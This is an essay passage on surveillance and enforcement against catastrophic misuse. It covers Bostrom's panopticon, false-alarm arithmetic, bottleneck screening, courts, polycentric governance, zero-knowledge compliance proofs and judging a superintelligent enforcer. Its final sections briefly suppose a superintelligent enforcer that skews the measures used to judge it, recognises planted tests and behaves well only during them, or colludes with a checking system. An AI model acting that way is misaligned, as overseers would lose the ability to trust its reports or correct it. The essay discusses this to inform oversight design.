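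An enforcer can do its job without being stronger than everyone else combined. Suppose seven holders each have a strength of 1, and strengths add up. An enforcer with a strength of 2.5 can defeat any two of them, but three that resist together can defeat it. Madison used similar arithmetic in *Federalist* 46, estimating that the federal government could field at most 30,000 soldiers against state militias of nearly half a million. But if the enforcer's strength tripled while the others' stayed the same, all seven together couldn't stop it. Inspecting everyone's systems might help it pull ahead, because it could combine the best methods it found.

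### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom argues that two capacities would together protect the world against most "black ball" technologies: policing good enough to stop almost anyone before they act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He illustrates the policing with a system he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Other staff and programs watch the officers. In 2019 he calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 a person a year, the system would take less than 1% of world output.

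Every state would have to take part. Bostrom says that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single well-run state to refuse out of respect for privacy. States might also have only days to act after somebody published a dangerous recipe, too little time to build such a system. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off.

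He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a tyrant would only have to switch it on. As safeguards, the system could require permission from several independent groups before it operated, and show each official only the information they needed. He adds that building a careful system in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it removed the need to build one hastily after an attack.

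Bostrom also warns that despots could use the system against rebels, and that majorities could use it to enforce conformity. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the result would be a bad singleton with no rivals to correct it. Stronger control at home could also make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting people. He does not say whether the system would be desirable overall.

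States with much weaker tools have already killed on an enormous scale. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38 million who died in battle. Many scholars think his figure is too high, but even half of it would exceed the battle deaths. Enforcers can also find plotters where none exist. In 1937 the Soviet leadership gave each region quotas of people to shoot or imprison, and local officials asked for larger ones. The secret police executed about 680,000 people in two years.

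The panopticon's operators would also have to stay in power to do their job, which would give them a reason to treat opponents as threats. They might suppress inventions that could weaken them, including antidotes that would end the emergency, and develop dangerous weapons themselves to stay ahead. Bostrom suggests that a world authority could keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break away, but he notes that during the Soviet coup of August 1991 the plotters held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

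Let *v* be the chance that the panopticon would prevent the devastation of civilisation, and *t* be how much it would raise the chance of lasting tyranny. If the tyranny would be half as bad as the devastation, the panopticon is worth having only when *v* is more than half of *t*. With *v* at 5%, the panopticon would be a mistake if *t* were 20%, but worthwhile if good restraints reduced *t* to 5%. Nobody knows either number, so whether the panopticon is worth having depends largely on whether the restraints would work.

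### A million false alarms

Suppose a billion people use powerful AI systems and 100 of them are planning mass murder. A detector catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a plotter.

Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". Jailing everyone this detector flagged would imprison about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. To reduce that to a hundred, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 100,000.

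Even then, the detector would have only a 37% chance of catching all 100 plotters. If one successful plot is enough for a catastrophe, accepting a million false alarms still wouldn't make people safe. If the detector judged everyone afresh each day and its mistakes were independent, it would also flag about 31% of innocent people at least once within a year.

A flag alone therefore shouldn't be enough for a warrant to search someone's home. It might justify a cheaper and less intrusive check, such as whether the person has access to a laboratory. Bostrom mentions sending an anonymous video clip to 100 random citizens and showing it to the police only if at least ten found it suspicious. If each citizen independently misjudged an innocent clip 5% of the time, about 28,000 of the million innocent people would still reach the police. That is a big improvement, but strangers would have watched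 clips of a million people's private lives.

People also need a way to appeal to somebody who doesn't rely on the same detector. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a British system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no real way to contest a flag, because the staff they dealt with relied on the system too.

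Appeals are harder when the list is secret, because telling everyone on it would warn the 99 plotters, but telling nobody would leave a million people unable to correct a mistake. One compromise is to notify people later, as American wiretap law does. The authorities normally have to notify the target within 90 days after the wiretap ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay.

### Watching bottlenecks instead

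The same detector would do much better if it screened fewer people. If all 100 plotters had to order synthetic DNA from suppliers with 100,000 customers in total, the detector would again find 99 plotters but flag only about 100 innocent people. About half of the roughly 200 people flagged would be plotters, and with so few cases, investigators could examine each one properly.

Most people would never come under suspicion, and a list of DNA customers would do little to help a government find its critics. SecureDNA, a free screening service, reduces the intrusion further. It compares scrambled versions of orders with a scrambled list of hazards, so suppliers don't have to reveal what their customers are buying.

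But monitoring a bottleneck catches only the people who have to pass through it. If 40 of the 100 plotters could make their own DNA, this detector would miss all 40. Bostrom recommends starting with measures of this kind, such as tracking important equipment, monitoring scientists in certain laboratories and improving whistleblower systems. He warns that they cover only some dangers and may stop working. Still, governments should exhaust these measures before they consider watching everybody, because mistakes would harm far fewer people and the measures would be much less useful to a tyrant.

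### Courts and deadlines

Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors would apply the separation of powers to AI. They treat the most influential AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. They argue that these systems now make decisions that institutions used to make, but don't claim that the systems are persons. They want to prevent any of the four from dominating the others. Independent bodies could demand evidence about AI systems and punish abuses, and the law could keep AI out of decisions about matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Communities could veto the use of AI in their area.

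A local veto makes sense for facial recognition on a town's streets, but it conflicts with Bostrom's remedy, because one town that refused to monitor pathogens could endanger everyone else. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little help with an authoritarian holder or a world authority that no electorate controls.

Courts have a long but uneven record of restraining governments. In the 1970s a Senate committee documented the FBI's spying on political activists, including Martin Luther King. Congress then created a secret court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. From 1979 to 2012 that court rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications, though it made officials change some others. Its judges usually heard only the government's side. In an open case in 2014, by contrast, the EU's highest court struck down a law that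 made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications. This suggests the detector's court should have a permanent advocate for the people it flags.

Time limits on power have a mixed record too. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the Roman dictators, who received emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The six-month limit worked while other Romans could punish a dictator who broke it.

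A modern version is the sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The US Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand business records. This power was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending it. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next deadline, in June 2015, forced Congress to vote again, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline helped once the public knew about the programme, but earlier deadlines had not stopped it.

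### Communities and overlapping authorities

Some activists want to take control of AI away from companies and regulators and give it to the communities it affects most. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* traces this idea to nineteenth-century anarchists, who thought that concentrated power always reproduces itself. The institute accepts that a Kenyan content moderator knows things about the job that an American ethics researcher can't. But it asks who would decide which community counts, and what would stop an organised minority from taking over. The people who attend public design sessions tend to be activists, academics and professionals. Someone would also have to fund shared computers, set technical standards and settle disputes between communities. Whoever did this would need power over the communities, and would have to be kept in check too.

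Cosmos Institute prefers polycentric governance, in which many authorities have limited and overlapping powers. Its main evidence comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. She found many arrangements that failed. In those that lasted, the users governed the resource themselves and noticed cheating as they went about their own work. Several kinds of monitoring overlapped, so cheating didn't become widespread when one of them failed. Near Valencia, local associations divide the water within each canal, and a higher court has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between them.

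For AI, the institute imagines doctors' licensing bodies refusing to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and insurers charging those practices more. A reader of the essay objected that professionals might call a tool unsafe to protect their jobs. The institute concedes that only a few companies would still build the strongest models, and it leaves matters such as securing model weights to states. Ostrom's cases are also easier to govern than AI. Farmers can see when a neighbour takes too much water, and they usually survive a bad season and can then change the rules. People might not notice a pathogen in time to survive it or change the rules.

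Overlapping authorities could still make the detector safer and more accurate. Suppose three agencies each run a detector as good as the original, and the detectors make mistakes independently.

| Agencies that must flag a person before police act | Plotters found, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | Nearly all | 3 million |
| Two of three | Nearly all | 3,000 |
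| All three | 97 | 1 |

Requiring flags from two of the three agencies would miss fewer threats and raise fewer false alarms than relying on a single detector. An agency that wanted to frame somebody would also need an accomplice. But real detectors would share some mistakes. If one innocent person in 10,000 looked suspicious to all three, perhaps because they studied viruses or wrote thrillers, even a rule requiring all three to agree would flag 100,000 people in a population of one billion. Allowing any agency to act alone would be worse than having only one, because each would add its own false alarms.

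### Checking without seeing

Three agencies would also collect three sets of private data, unless they could check people and companies without seeing the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball, and a friend wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The inspector hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether the inspector swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the inspector can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

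Companies could use such proofs to satisfy a regulator without revealing trade secrets. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes them for software audits and tries the method on a financial risk auditing case. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) applies the idea to AI answers that depend on confidential outside data, such as medical records. The paper cites earlier work showing that short checks of such answers that take little computation have limits even when nobody needs privacy.

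Governments could also check whether a company had broken a limit on training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre produces a receipt for every job. Each receipt proves how much computing the job used and that it wasn't part of a forbidden training run, without revealing what the job was. If the centre can do 100 units of work a month and its receipts cover 97, inspectors need only ask about the other three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests secure computer clusters that both sides can inspect, which could take in a lot of secret information but release little more than a finding on compliance.

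No government has yet relied on these methods to enforce an AI treaty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the secure areas built into AI chips still need research before regulators can use them to confirm what a data centre is running. Receipts also can't expose a data centre that nobody has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record evidence of what a cluster does, but it doesn't cover undeclared computers, so somebody would still have to search for them by more intrusive means.

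A zero-knowledge proof can keep people's data private and still enforce an unfair rule. A government could use one to check that nobody had read a banned newspaper, for example. Citizens therefore need to know what the system checks for, and a court needs the power to strike down any test that goes beyond the law.

### Judging a superintelligent enforcer

The enforcer might itself be a superintelligence. Rost argues that theories of good government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He considers a superintelligence with a limited legal role, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and assumes it at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests: whether its authority is legitimate, whether it answers for its actions, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they avoid being dominated by it, whether its role stays limited, and whether society could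 cope if it failed.

The arrangement fails structurally on four of them. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its role, and several systems could check one another so that society didn't depend on just one. The problems of legitimacy and domination are harder. He doesn't think existing theory explains how to justify a decision to people who could never follow the reasoning, or how they could effectively contest an authority that always outperforms them.

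Checks that are independent today could also fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its leaders and eventually replace them, and their own economists can see whether inflation is on target. All these checks depend on outsiders who can judge the bank's work. Publishing a superintelligence's reasons, questioning it and punishing it might all become formalities if nobody could judge its work.

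Keeping an enforcer's role limited would be hard because success would create pressure to expand it. Legislatures might give the enforcer more problems to handle, or let it exceed its powers in a crisis and approve this afterwards. The EU shows how weak a formal objection can be. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed law on collective action, such as strikes, triggering the first "yellow card", which only required the European Commission to review the proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but cited a lack of support among governments.

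Rost's tests come from democratic theory, but he says existing institutions get mixed results on them, which suggests that the tests aren't rigged against a superintelligent ruler. A better objection to the tests is that people can judge results without understanding how someone achieved them, as patients do with surgeons. Rost accepts that this might work in some fields, but he warns that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it. If it claimed to have prevented 40 attacks, outsiders would struggle to check, because none of the attacks had happened.

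Overseers could partly get round this by planting harmless fake plots to see whether they are caught. In 2015 undercover US government investigators got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, without needing to understand how the screeners made decisions. Overseers could also plant innocent people who look suspicious, to measure false alarms. But a superintelligence might recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

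AI tools might help overseers keep up. Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues want public AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies. A judge could then use a separate system to look for errors in a warrant request. The enforcer mustn't supply that system or be able to alter it, and even then the two might miss the same errors or collude. Nobody has tested this against a superintelligence. Courts could begin with easier tests, by giving auditors AI help with old surveillance cases whose mistakes are already known.

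### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a way to think about how much power an enforcer should have. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives between a state too weak to prevent violence and one too strong for society to restrain. To stay in this corridor, the state and society both have to keep growing stronger, with citizens finding new ways to control the state as it gains new powers.

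Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, applied this idea to AI on a podcast that Harris co-hosts. He thinks AI strengthens both sides, because security agencies can analyse far more data while ordinary people could gain the powers of a CIA agent. A country could therefore leave the corridor in either direction. Hammond thinks some Arab states failed after 2011 because they were poorly adapted to social media, which let citizens organise and expose corruption. China responded by tightening its control over information.

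To show how societies might adapt, he imagines that everyone suddenly gets glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, line their homes with materials that block the rays, or let the government confiscate the glasses and keep them for itself. He expects a mix of all three. He says that some kind of surveillance state "probably is going to be inevitable" and that what matters is how people limit and govern it.

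"Inevitable" may be too strong, since courts and legislatures have ended some surveillance programmes. But Hammond is right that limits matter more as monitoring gets cheaper. He wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead in AI and to export surveillance tools with privacy protections built in. A foreign government could remove or ignore those protections, though.

The corridor is also harder to apply to a world authority, because the people under it couldn't flee or get help from abroad. It would be safest to strengthen the courts, legislatures and journalists before the police. For example, lawmakers could keep a new detector switched off until the court overseeing it had the staff and computers to check its decisions independently.
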